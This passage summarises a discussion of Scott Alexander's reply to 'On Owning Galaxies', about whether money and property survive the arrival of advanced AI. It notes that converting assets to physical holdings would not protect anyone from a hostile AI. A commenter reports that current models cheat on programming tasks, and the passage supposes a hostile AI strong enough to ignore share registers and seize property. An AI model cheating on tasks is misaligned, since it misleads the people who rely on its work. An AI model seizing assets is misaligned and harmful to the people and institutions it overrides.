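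Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes a middle position in a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. But if AIs reliably follow the rules their developers give them, he thinks today's economy could grow into the next one with money still in use. In his view, the company leaders and officials in charge would mostly be rich people with a stake in the existing order, and nobody would have much time to replace it. Another commenter objects that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not absorbed those rules deeply.

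Converting financial assets into physical ones early would protect people less against a hostile AI than it protects someone in a dispute with a bank. A bank that refuses a customer leaves him his house and gold, but an AI strong enough to ignore a share register could probably take those too.
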